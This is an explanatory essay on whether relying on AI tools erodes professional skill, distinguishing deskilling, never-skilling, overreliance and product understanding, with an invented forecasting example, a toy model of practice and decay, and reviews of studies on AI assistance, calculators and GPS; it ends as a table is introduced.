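# Whether relying on AI tools erodes professional skill and understanding

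## What deskilling means and how it can be measured

Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill that a person once had. Engineers and psychologists worried about it long before current AI systems, mostly in connection with automatic machinery. The worry has returned because AI now drafts contracts, writes software and reads medical images, and people who hand over such work stop practising it. People who debate deskilling tend to confuse three questions: whether a skill has faded, whether the person still understands the work that goes out under their name, and whether either loss does any harm. These questions need separate answers, because a person can lose a skill that nobody will need again, or keep all their skills and still not know what is in a report they are responsible for.

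Deskilling is the decline of a skill someone already had, while never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. Suppose a furniture wholesaler buys an AI tool that forecasts monthly sales from order data. A senior analyst who built the forecast by hand for ten years now lets the tool do it. When the tool goes down a year later, she builds the forecast slowly and makes mistakes she would not have made before, so she has been deskilled. A graduate who joined after the tool arrived has never built a forecast and doesn't know how, which is never-skilling.

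In April the tool counts a large cancelled order as a sale. Another analyst on the team has made a rough estimate that happens to be right, but he drops it and sends the tool's figure. His mistake is overreliance, which means accepting a tool's output when one's own judgement or a check would have given a better result. He hasn't lost any skill. The head of sales then signs the forecast and presents it to the board, but can't answer when a director asks why June is down and what would happen if the largest customer left. The head of sales lacks product understanding, which is the ability to explain, predict, repair and change a piece of work one is responsible for.

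Any of these can occur without the others. The head of sales may be the best forecaster in the company but not have opened the file. The graduate could study this forecast line by line until he can answer every question about it, and still be unable to start the next one from scratch. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case in medicine, where a second-year resident, a doctor still in training, had an AI-generated note that was flawless in structure and detail but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it.

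Never-skilling is harder to notice than deskilling. The senior analyst's work can be compared with an earlier standard, but the graduate never had the skill, and Tsim and colleagues point out that assessments that assume earlier competence do not record this as deterioration. Never-skilling is not always harmful. They repeat the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole operations became standard, and who never learned to operate without the technique and do not need to. The example is arguable, since surgeons do sometimes have to switch to an open operation halfway through, but whether a missing skill matters still depends on whether anyone will have to use it. Medical writers also use the term mis-skilling, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* defines as acquiring or reinforcing a distorted competence by absorbing a tool's errors.

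Overreliance is the most precisely defined of these terms because it concerns single decisions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat it as a behavior, unlike trust, which is a feeling. They also distinguish it from long-term dependence on a tool, and note that either can arise without the other. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes an experiment to measure it. Participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, then answer again. They have overrelied on the AI if they switch from a correct answer to follow incorrect advice. They answer before seeing the advice because researchers otherwise could not tell whether they had followed it or reached the same answer on their own.

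### An older meaning of the word

"Deskill" originally described what employers did to jobs. The *Oxford English Dictionary* dates the word to 1941, in the sense of converting work that needs a skilled worker into work that does not. In *Upskill Your Career*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2017) reported an earlier use, from February 1938. Sir Cyril Newall, then head of the Royal Air Force, told a dinner of aircraft inspection staff that it was possible to "de-skill" aircraft-building jobs but not inspection.

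Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith and pipefitter, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that management splits skilled work into simple tasks and hands them to different people. In one of his examples, a tinsmith with a large order for funnels cuts out all the pieces before rolling any of them, on his own initiative, because that saves time. He would not choose to spend his life cutting out pieces. An employer goes further and gives each task to a different worker, because several people who can each do one simple task cost less than people who can do the whole job. Braverman took this point about wages from Charles Babbage, who made it in 1832. Carried far enough, dividing work this way leaves each step "divorced, so far as possible, from special knowledge and training".

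This argument doesn't require anyone to lose ability. The tinsmith can still make a funnel, but his employer no longer pays him to. The senior analyst has the same title and the same forecast due every month, but she is less able than she was. Simplifying a job can lead to a loss of skill, and a tinsmith who does nothing but cut for ten years will probably solder badly afterward. But evidence that jobs have become simpler does not show that people have become worse at anything. The long dispute over whether Braverman neglected "reskilling", which John Bellamy Foster describes in his introduction to the 1998 edition, is about jobs rather than individual ability.

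Current writing often conflates the two. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, a magazine article for computing professionals in Communications of the ACM, groups scribes and secretaries whose occupations disappeared with people whose abilities erode because they no longer use them. Medical authors also use the word for other problems. In *Ontological deskilling*, Germenis (2026) sorts their accounts into skills that weaken because a machine does the task, judgement that shifts towards the machine's errors, and doctors who end up merely approving its output. Only the first is deskilling in the sense of loss through disuse, and the second is mostly overreliance.

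### Assisted and unaided scores

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the tool, and unaided performance is how well they do it without. A good assisted score is no evidence of a good unaided one, because it measures the combined work of the person and the tool. If the tool would score 85 alone, anyone who submits its output unchanged scores 85, including someone who would score 20 without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that research on human-AI collaboration has focused on joint performance, and that much less is known about how to support people's own performance once the AI is gone.

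Suppose the senior analyst takes two forecasting tests when the tool arrives, one with it and one without, and two more of equal difficulty a year later. Colleagues at another branch, who never get the tool, take the unaided test on the same dates. The scores, all invented, are out of 100.

| | At the start | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst with the tool | 85 | 88 | +3 |
| Analyst unaided | 70 | 60 | −10 |
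| Colleagues without the tool, unaided | 70 | 67 | −3 |

A manager who looks only at her daily work sees the top row and concludes that she is getting better. She may be getting better at using the tool, or the vendor may have improved it, but her forecasting without it has dropped by 10 points. Colleagues who didn't use the tool dropped by 3, perhaps because the market became harder to predict or the second test was harder than intended. The same causes presumably lowered her score by about as much, which leaves 10 − 3 = 7 points to attribute to the tool, if the groups were otherwise alike.

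The conclusion depends on that "if". If the firm gave the tool to its busiest branch, a year of overwork might explain the 7 points. If the analyst asked for the tool because she was already tired of forecasting, that might explain them too. Assigning the tool at random removes such differences on average, given enough people. A real study would need many analysts anyway, because one person's score can move by several points after a bad night.

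Without the colleagues, a study can only compare performance before and after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, changes in the mix of cases and the season as other possible explanations for a difference found this way in a hospital. Germenis raises a subtler possibility, that a skill may be intact but no longer fit the task because the task has changed. His example is doctors who learned their diagnoses under disease categories that genetics has since redrawn. A forecaster whose firm has moved from shops to online sales could have the same problem. A comparison group helps rule out much of this, as long as its members face the same changes.

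Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, put the comparison in formal terms. Their "skilling effect" at a given time is

A tool's effect on skill can be measured as the average result of people who have just lost the tool after using it, minus the average result the same people would have had if they had never had it.

No one can be in both conditions, so the second average has to come from a comparison group. For the analyst, the difference is 60 − 67 = −7. A negative value suggests deskilling, and a positive one suggests that people learned from working with the tool. In the proposed trial, some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it on staggered dates, so researchers can estimate the effect after different lengths of use.

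They also compare this with a common design that assigns the tool afresh for every decision, so that the same doctor gets help with one patient and none with the next. This design is cheap to run but badly suited to this question, because the unaided decisions come from people who use the tool on their other cases. If using it has made them worse, their unaided decisions lower the baseline, and the tool looks more useful than it is. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with the way people change over repeated use. They call the rigorous measurement of deskilling an open question.

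Their own measure doesn't distinguish lost skill from missed growth, though. If the colleagues had improved from 70 to 75 while the analyst stayed at 70, the skilling effect would be −5, even though she had lost nothing. She would have missed a year's growth, which is closer to never-skilling. To show deskilling in the strict sense, a study needs the person's earlier unaided score as well as the comparison group. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has both. Its participants solved logic puzzles unaided, then went through a phase in which some could ask an AI for help, then worked unaided again, alongside a group that never had the AI. The experiment also randomly gave some people a stronger incentive than others to avoid asking for help. This is useful because people who choose to ask for a lot of help may have been weaker or less interested from the beginning.

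None of these scores measures product understanding. To measure it, someone has to show the finished forecast to the person who signed it and ask for an explanation, a prediction or a repair.

### Why an unaided score falls

Even if the tool caused the seven-point drop in the analyst's score, the drop is not a direct measure of lost ability. She may have forgotten how to do parts of the work, such as correcting for the Christmas peak, so that she gets them wrong however hard she tries.

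A professional may still have a skill but not try as hard, or may stop watching for errors because the tool usually catches them. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes how this might happen. People get used to quick solutions and lose patience with slow reasoning. They feel less like the author of work that a machine mostly produced, and they have fewer chances to gain mastery, which is a large part of what makes difficult work worth doing.

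The remaining explanation is that her attention has moved. For a year she has spent her time on odd orders and the written commentary, and she now passes quickly over the seasonal correction because the tool used to handle it. In endoscopy, where doctors inspect the gut with a camera, the newsletter samirgrovermd reports a suggestion that clinicians change where they look and how they search because they expect the system to mark suspicious areas. A test that covers only the neglected part of the job will then exaggerate the damage, because the analyst may have got better at spotting odd orders. This would be skill reallocation, in which a person practises one part of a job less because a tool does it, and another part more.

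To separate the three, a researcher can change one thing at a time and see whether the 7-point gap closes. The first step is to offer a good bonus for accuracy on the unaided test. Her colleagues must get the same offer, because money may raise their scores too. If they go from 67 to 70 and she goes from 60 to 70, the gap was due to effort. If she reaches only 63, the gap is still 7 points and effort doesn't explain it. The researcher can then tell her and her colleagues which part of the forecast needs care. If the gap closes at this step, she still knows how to make the correction but had stopped looking at that part. A gap that remains after both steps is the best evidence of lost ability.

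More detailed records help measure deskilling. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) counts solved and skipped problems separately after taking the AI away, treating skips as a sign of reduced persistence. People also skip problems they cannot solve, so the count works best together with the bonus. For visual work, eye tracking can record whether people still search the whole image.

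Telling people where to look is the weakest of these tests, because in some trades knowing where to look is most of the skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes how an endoscopist's eyes move over the tissue as a crucial skill in its own right, so telling the doctor where the growth is would give away the answer. A fairer test asks the doctor to search the way they did before the tool was introduced, and checks their eye movements to see whether they can. If they can't, they have lost an ability and not just shifted their attention.

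Reduced effort can also lead to a loss of skill, because an analyst who stops trying also stops practising. A bonus that would close the performance gap this year may not close it next year, and researchers cannot tell from a single round of testing whether the gap is becoming harder to close.

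## How practice builds skill and delegation removes it

Whether a gap like the analyst's grows depends mainly on how much of the forecast she still does herself. To correct for the Christmas peak by hand, she has to recall how sales behaved in earlier Decembers, choose a method and work out a figure. In January she sees from the actual sales that her forecast was 8% too high. She adjusts the method, and after several Christmases she makes the correction quickly and seldom gets it badly wrong. If she then stops making the correction herself, the skill fades.

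A tool that gives her a finished forecast breaks this chain at the first step, because she recalls nothing and chooses no method. She can still see in January that the forecast was 8% too high, but the error teaches her little because it came from the tool's method. She also gets no repetition, so her skill keeps fading as it would during any long break. A tool that only checks a forecast she has already made would leave most of the chain intact, since she still does the work and finds out sooner where it went wrong.

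### Difficulty and disuse

Practice often works better when something makes it harder. Donovan and Radosevich (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect*, combined 63 studies that compared practice spread over time with practice crammed together. Spaced practice improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations more on average, enough to move an average learner to about the 68th percentile, although the effect also depended on the task. Spacing probably helps because people forget a little between sessions and have to work to recall it. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call such obstacles "desirable difficulties".

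But the effort has to go into what the person is trying to learn. KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect add to evidence* describes a 2021 experiment in which some people searched the internet for information and others read it on a screen. The searchers worked harder but learned less, even though they found the information. An analyst who spends an hour getting a good forecast out of an AI tool may likewise be practising how to use the tool and doing very little forecasting.

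*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, gives the best estimate of how fast unused skills fade. People lost half their accuracy gains from training after about six and a half months without using a skill, and half their speed gains after about 13 months. Someone out of practice may therefore work at nearly the old pace while making more mistakes, which a manager who mostly notices lateness may miss.

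These figures cover skills with a physical component, and forecasting has almost none. Office skills may fade faster, since *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found more decay in more mentally demanding tasks. Rates of decay also differ a lot within one profession. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, skill with a defibrillator declines four to six months after training and skill in keyhole surgery after six to eight months, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. Most studies of decay, the review notes, tested novices or recent graduates, so they are weaker evidence about people with ten years' experience.

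### Cognitive offloading and the 2011 memory experiments

Psychologists study delegation as cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task, such as writing a shopping list or asking a chatbot a question. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, summarise the research as finding that offloading usually improves performance on the task at hand and that people do it more than they need to. The paper describes concerns about long-term harm as "mainly speculative".

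The psychologist Benjamin Storm told UC Santa Cruz (2018) that people who get used to searching for information retrieve it from memory less often, and so miss the learning that retrieval brings. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* cites work by Kelly and Risko in which people made an effort to study when they expected to have no external record later, and relied on the record when they expected to have one.

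The most famous evidence in this field has replicated poorly. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported four experiments. In the first, students answered trivia questions and then identified the colour of printed words as fast as they could. They were slower with words such as "Google" and "browser" after hard questions, which the researchers took to mean that the questions had made the students think of computers. In the other experiments, people typed trivia statements into a computer and remembered the statements better when they knew the computer would not save them.

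The colour-naming result did not replicate in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, a 2018 project that repeated 21 published studies. The p-value was 0.26 in the first round and 0.45 after the team added more participants. Sparrow objected that the team had shown words more than once, changed a memory task that ran alongside, and used computer terms that had become outdated. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, addressed these objections in a new version of the experiment and again did not find the effect. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

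Those two failures concern whether hard questions bring computers to mind, which has little to do with skill. The experiments on saved statements are more relevant and have replicated somewhat better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found the effect again, but only after a practice round had shown people that the computer saved reliably. The original study had no such round, as McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* points out, so it is unclear why the effect should need one. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite the 2011 paper as part of the field's history but do not count it as evidence, which seems right.

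Even a solid result would have applied only to remembering single statements. An analyst who can't recall last March's sales because they are in a file hasn't become a worse forecaster. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI may differ from earlier aids because it takes over composing an answer as well as storage and calculation, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support. *Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis by Gong and Yang (2024), found that people who already knew more were less susceptible to the effects of heavy searching, which hints that beginners may be more vulnerable.

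### A simple model of practice and decay

A small model shows how practice and fading combine. Let S be a person's skill, from 0 for a complete beginner to 1 for the best they could be, and let p be the share of the work they do by hand. In each period,

change in S = g·p·(1 − S) − d·S

The first term is learning. It grows with the share done by hand, and it shrinks as S approaches 1 because there is less left to learn. The second term is fading, which takes away a fixed fraction d of whatever skill there is. Skill stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

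S = gp / (gp + d)

Nobody has fitted this model to data, and the numbers below are only illustrative. Each period is one week, and the learning rate g is 0.2. The table gives the level at which skill settles for two rates of fading.

| Share of work done by hand (p) | Skill settles at, if d = 0.02 | Skill settles at, if d = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
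| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In the middle column, handing over half the work reduces skill very little. The serious loss comes when someone cuts the share they do by hand from a fifth to a twentieth, and it comes slowly. An expert who starts at a skill level of 0.91 and cuts their share to a twentieth is still at 0.45 after a year, and is falling toward 0.33. A newcomer who starts from zero with the same tool reaches 0.26 in that year and is rising toward the same 0.33, so deskilling and never-skilling lead to the same level here.

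The model's results depend heavily on the fading rate, d, and researchers know little about that rate for office work. With no practice, a d of 0.02 halves a skill in 34 weeks, or about eight months, which lies between the meta-analysis's figures for accuracy and speed. But some skills last longer. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues, 2026) retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. The students had kept about 76% of their gain in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their gain in quality ratings. With d at 0.02, the model predicts they would have kept only 35%. A d between roughly 0.005 and 0.01 fits their results, and at 0.005 even someone who does just a twentieth of the work by hand settles at a skill level of 0.67.

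The same students show that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, which the model does not account for. When they repeated the task after a break of about five minutes, their speed returned to its level just after the course, while their errors and quality ratings improved but did not fully recover. Part of this improvement may have been warming up, since the students had a warm-up before the earlier tests but not before the one a year later. In the model, an expert whose skill has fallen to 0.45 is identical to a beginner who has reached 0.45, so an employer who relied on it would spend too much on retraining.

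The model also gives every hour of handwork equal value. If the tool handles the routine cases, the analyst may learn more from each hour she spends on the unusual ones, or she may lose the practice that helps her recognise them. The model also keeps p fixed, but in practice a person whose skill is slipping will probably hand over more work, which lowers p and makes the skill slip further.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) builds some of this feedback into a larger model, which tracks two broad abilities instead of one skill. Fluid intelligence is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence is accumulated knowledge. Each supports the other, and a third variable, machine capability, can strengthen or weaken that support.

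In one set of runs, AI wears down reasoning directly but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. When the help is proportionally smaller than the harm, both abilities settle below their starting level. When it is between 1 and 1.89 times as large, knowledge rises while reasoning falls, and above 1.89 times both rise. With the harm held at 0.5, help of 0.25 lowers reasoning by about 6 points and knowledge by about 4 on a scale like an IQ test's, while help of 1.2 raises reasoning by about 2 points and knowledge by about 12.

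In the larger model, knowledge can also collapse if AI weakens the step from reasoning to knowledge so much that knowledge no longer has a stable level. A small further increase in machine capability can then tip a person into continuing decline. The one-line model has no such tipping point, because skill always settles at some level. This difference is a reason to be careful with both models. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the size of AI's effects and varied it, because they know of no multi-year record of people's abilities under steady AI use from which to estimate it. Their results show that similar equations can produce decline, gain or a mixture, but not which of these is happening.

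### Three experiments that took the AI away

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, published in April 2026, Grace Liu and colleagues tested what happens just after people delegate work to AI. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each solution, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. The control group worked on all 15 without help. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem.

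The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and several corrections, and the third used reading questions like those on American college entrance tests. The table shows the shares of the final, unaided problems that people solved and skipped.

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
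| 2, fractions | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3, reading | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The large gap in experiment 1 is hard to trust. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. They also dropped anyone who failed an attention check. But people in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. The exclusions removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group (3%) and 43 of the 163 in the control group (26%). Assignment was random, so the AI group probably still included about 44 people who would have been removed had they been in the control group. If those 44 solved none of the final problems and everyone else did as well as the control group, the AI group would average 0.56, almost exactly what the experiment found. The exclusions could therefore in principle account for the entire difference.

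Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and designed experiment 2 to remove it. Everyone first attempted three easy fraction problems unaided, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants, 11.7% and 12.9%. The control group also had a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, which the researchers removed at the same time as the other group's assistant. The gap in solved problems shrank to about a third of its former size but remained statistically significant. It also held among people who had got all three easy fractions right, with solve rates of 0.78 against 0.85.

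Experiment 2 gives little support to the claim that AI made people give up, because the difference in skipping was not significant (p = 0.24). Skipped problems counted as wrong, so any extra skipping also lowered the solve rate. Among attempted problems, the AI group got about 79% right and the control group about 83%. The reading experiment provides better evidence on persistence because the difference in skipping was significant, but it had only 168 people after exclusions and counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

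These people cannot have lost the ability to multiply fractions in a quarter of an hour. Even at the faster rate of fading, a skill in the model declines by only 2% in a week of complete disuse. One plausible explanation is that they missed practice. The control group had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand, and the first of the three final problems was identical to one of them. Another is that they made less effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary work starts to feel slow. A bonus for correct answers would have helped separate the two explanations, but nobody received one.

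A change of method could also lower the score for a while. Florean and colleagues study people who plan routes on a map, some of whom are allowed to use a pen. Those with a pen mark the stops and can see a good route, while those without one have to remember the stops and plan piece by piece. A person who loses the pen has to switch to the harder method, and may do badly at first without having forgotten anything. Removing the control group's sidebar meant that both groups had the same change of screen, but only the AI group had to change how they worked. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. To show lasting atrophy, researchers would have to follow people through months of use and test them again long after the AI was taken away.

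In experiment 2, the AI group's results varied with how people used the assistant. The 61% who said they had mainly taken answers solved 0.65 of the final problems and skipped 0.13. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 0.76 and skipped 0.05, much like the control group. This doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers are not, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The remaining 12% said they had not used it at all. They had worked by hand just as the control group had, yet they solved 0.89 of the final problems against the control group's 0.77. The assistant can't have caused that gap, so they were probably better at fractions or keener from the start, even though the groups had scored about the same on the three easy problems. The people who took answers may have been worse at fractions or less keen from the start.

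A school trial in Turkey provides stronger evidence because students were randomly assigned different kinds of help. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted use of GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students did 48% better in practice than students who had no AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Jolakoski and colleagues note that students given a version with guardrails gained even more in practice and did not do significantly worse in the exam. The form of the help therefore seems to matter, at least for teenagers learning mathematics.

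*Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports a similar effect outside an experiment. Using millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, it finds that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. These students were still acquiring the skill, as were the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's 2026 trial, who were learning an unfamiliar library. Low scores in such studies are therefore a sign of never-skilling, or failing to acquire a skill in the first place, and don't show how quickly a practised professional would decline.

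## The comparison with cooking, car repair, calculators and satellite navigation

Most experiments with AI follow people for minutes or months, whereas people have relied on ready-made meals, garages and calculators for decades. Some take this longer history as proof that there is little to worry about. Their argument has four steps:

1. People stopped cooking from scratch and repairing their own machines.
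2. No serious harm followed.
3. AI is another tool of this kind.
4. So the worry about AI and skill is misplaced.

The worry is old. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns about cognitive offloading*, list calculators, satellite navigation and the internet as earlier aids that people welcomed while fearing for their minds, and cite Nicholas Carr's article "Is Google making us stupid?" as a typical expression of the fear. If these earlier fears proved unfounded, that would be some reason to discount the current one. But "no serious harm followed" could mean either that people still understood food and engines after they stopped cooking and repairing cars, or that they lost this understanding and managed well without it.

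These two claims lead to different conclusions about AI. If people still understand the work they hand over, a lawyer who lets AI draft her contracts should still understand contracts, and researchers can test whether she does. If people lost their understanding and it didn't matter, the lawyer may well lose hers too. Anyone making the argument then needs a reason to think her loss will be as harmless as forgetting a recipe.

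### Whether people still know how to cook and repair

Many households cook on some evenings and heat a ready-made meal on others, so "stopped" is too strong a word for cooking. In the simple model of practice and decay, with the same illustrative numbers and the faster rate of fading, someone who cooks two evenings a week settles at a skill level of 0.74, compared with 0.91 for someone who cooks every evening. A country's households could therefore cook far less than they used to and still include plenty of competent cooks.

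Time-use surveys can't settle whether cooking skills have declined, because they record how long people cook, not whether they could make a stew without instructions. A proper test would give similar people the same ingredients and the same task, decades apart. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, points out that skills fade by degrees, so the test would also need to grade performance on a scale rather than as pass or fail.

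Most car owners do almost none of their own repairs, so they have little skill to preserve. Comparing them with earlier drivers is difficult because cars have changed. A home mechanic in 1965 knew how to clean a carburettor, which new cars don't have. Today's driver may be no less capable but own a car that is harder to repair at home. Even so, it would be hard to argue that the typical driver understands an engine without ever having worked on one.

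More plausibly, people lost some understanding, and the loss did a little damage. A customer who doesn't know what a worn brake disc looks like can't tell whether a $400 repair is necessary, and someone who never cooks has less idea how much salt is in dinner. Warranties, safety inspections, food labels and second opinions limit the harm. Not understanding engines does little harm partly because other people check the work, so anyone who uses the example to defend relying on AI has to say who will check work done with AI.

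### Calculators

Calculators are the best-studied precedent. In a survey of the evidence on AI and human skill, Margondai and colleagues report that two meta-analyses of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' problem-solving and their skill at carrying out calculations correctly. Hembree and Dessart (1986) covered 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) covered 54. About half of the studies in the 1986 analysis found no significant difference between students who used calculators and those who didn't, although the combined results were positive at most grade levels. NCTM's *Calculator Use*, a research brief from the American mathematics teachers' council, also reports no harm to skills and a better grasp of mathematical concepts.

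In Ellington's analysis, students' skills improved when they had the calculator during the test, and the results were mixed when they didn't. The clear gains are therefore in assisted performance, and the mixed results are more useful for judging whether calculators erode skill. If calculators had badly damaged arithmetic, unaided scores should have dropped consistently, but they didn't.

These children also still had mathematics lessons, in which a teacher explained what division was for and made them practise, so the calculator replaced only part of the work they did by hand. Timing also seems to matter. Richard Smith and Arafat Kabir of Johns Hopkins University, writing for Work Shift (2026), say that students with sustained access to calculators used a wider range of approaches to problems, but that mental arithmetic suffered significantly when children were given calculators before they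 had learned the basics. That would be never-skilling, and it fits the results of the Turkish school trial with GPT-4.

Classroom studies can't show how thirty years of using calculators affects an adult. The blogger carlolc wrote *No, AI won't deskill students* after the University of Chicago announced that it would give all its students access to the AI model Claude. In the post, carlolc admits that hardly anyone could now do long division on paper with much confidence, but argues that this is no loss because people no longer need to do it. This is a reasonable defence of calculators, but because carlolc accepts that the skill has gone, it doesn't support the idea that people keep abilities they have stopped using.

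### Satellite navigation

Research on satellite navigation bears more directly on deskilling because it tests people without the tool. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) assessed the lifetime GPS use of 50 regular drivers, then used navigation tasks in virtual environments to test how well they remembered landmarks, whether they formed a mental map and what strategies they used. Drivers with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory when navigating unaided. Thirteen of the drivers returned three years later, and greater GPS use in the meantime was associated with a steeper decline in spatial memory.

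Nobody assigned these drivers to use GPS, so the heavy users may have differed from the others in other ways, such as how often they drove to unfamiliar places. The follow-up is better evidence because it compares people with their own earlier scores, but it included only 13 people, so two or three unusual results could change the outcome. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) note in *How is GPS used?* that there is little research on how GPS use relates to navigating without it, and even less on how people use it. Some drivers study the route on the map before they leave and look at the screen only when they are unsure, while others turn whenever the voice gives an instruction. Both count as GPS users, but the first group still gets some practice at navigating.

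If GPS did cause the decline, people lost some of their ability to navigate unaided, and the claim that delegation leaves abilities intact is wrong in at least this case. How much the loss matters depends on a person's circumstances, which a test of spatial memory doesn't measure. A commuter with a charged phone may never notice it, while an ambulance driver with the same test score would notice within a minute if the screen went blank.

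### Technology use in old age

The most reassuring evidence is about ageing. Benge and Scullin (2025) searched for studies of adults over 50 that related their use of digital technology to cognitive ability or a diagnosis of dementia. They found 136 suitable papers and could pool the results of 57. The studies covered 411,430 adults, according to *Pandora's box*, a short summary of the analysis. People who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, and their cognition declined more slowly. The association remained after Benge and Scullin accounted for demographic, social, economic and health differences, and for cognitive reserve, the mind's ability to keep working well despite ageing or damage to the brain.

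All of these studies were observational. People in the early stages of decline may give up their computers because they find them confusing, which would make computers look protective even if they did nothing. The adjustments for health and cognitive reserve reduce this problem but can't eliminate it. Margondai and colleagues call the analysis the largest relevant to the subject and say it favours a "technological reserve" over "digital dementia". That conclusion seems fair as a statement about dementia.

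The analysis gives good reason to doubt that digital devices wear down older people's minds in general, but it is much weaker evidence about skill. A lawyer can have no cognitive impairment and still be unable to draft a contract, so a law firm can't use the analysis to predict what will happen to its drafting. Using technology also involves a lot besides delegation. A 75-year-old who learns to use a new phone and writes to her grandchildren on it is probably exercising her mind more than resting it.

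### Four ways in which tools differ

Experience with calculators and GPS suggests that people can lose an unaided skill without much harm, at least when they no longer need it. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how similar the cases are, and four differences seem to matter most.

One difference is whether the person buys the product or is responsible for it. Someone who buys a frozen lasagne has to decide whether to eat it, and the manufacturer is responsible for what is inside. A driver who takes a car to a garage is in the same position as the person buying the lasagne. Nearly all the familiar examples of harmless ignorance involve buyers like these. A lawyer who sends out a contract that AI has written is in the manufacturer's position, and her client is the buyer, who doesn't need to know how contracts work.

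Another difference is whether specialists keep the skill. When households cooked less and drivers stopped repairing their cars, society kept those skills because cooks, food technologists and mechanics still had them. With AI, the specialist is often the one who hands over the work. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that generative AI currently puts less pressure on the physical skills of craftspeople than on knowledge work done at a computer, where it lets novices produce expert-level output. If most lawyers stop drafting, clients will have fewer people to turn to who can do it. The closest precedents are professionals whose own work was automated, such as pilots and accountants, and their record is less reassuring than that of home cooks.

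Tools also differ in how reliable they are and how easy it is to see them fail. A working calculator gives the right answer to the sum someone typed in. In a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man named Otto relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory, without checking what it says. Margondai and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a language model as Otto treats his notebook, because models express high confidence whether or not they are right. They cite research from 2024 in which models mostly stated 80% to 100% confidence, regardless of accuracy. Models have improved a great deal since then, but even rare errors are hard to spot when they read as smoothly as the text around them.

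In a post, carlolc argues that people will keep the skills they need however reliable AI is. If AI is bad at a task, people who depend on it will produce poor work and get poor marks, so they will learn to do the task properly. If AI is good at the task, they no longer need the skill. But the argument fails, as carlolc recognises, when poor work passes, which carlolc blames on universities that reward fluent but empty essays. The same thing can happen at work, where nobody grades a contract when the parties sign it. Many tools will also be too reliable to push people to learn the task, but not reliable enough to make the skill unnecessary. If a tool gets 98 contracts out of 100 right, a lawyer may stop drafting, but she still needs her skill for the other two and doesn't know which two they are.

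Finally, a tool can take over one step or the reasoning itself. Someone who divides 1,460 by 12 on a calculator has already decided to divide by 12. Generative AI can make that decision too, but people can also use it for a single step. A lawyer might settle the terms of a deal and ask AI only to tidy the wording of one clause, or might paste in the client's email and ask for a contract, which hands over most of the thinking.

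The table applies these differences to three products. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can carry out.

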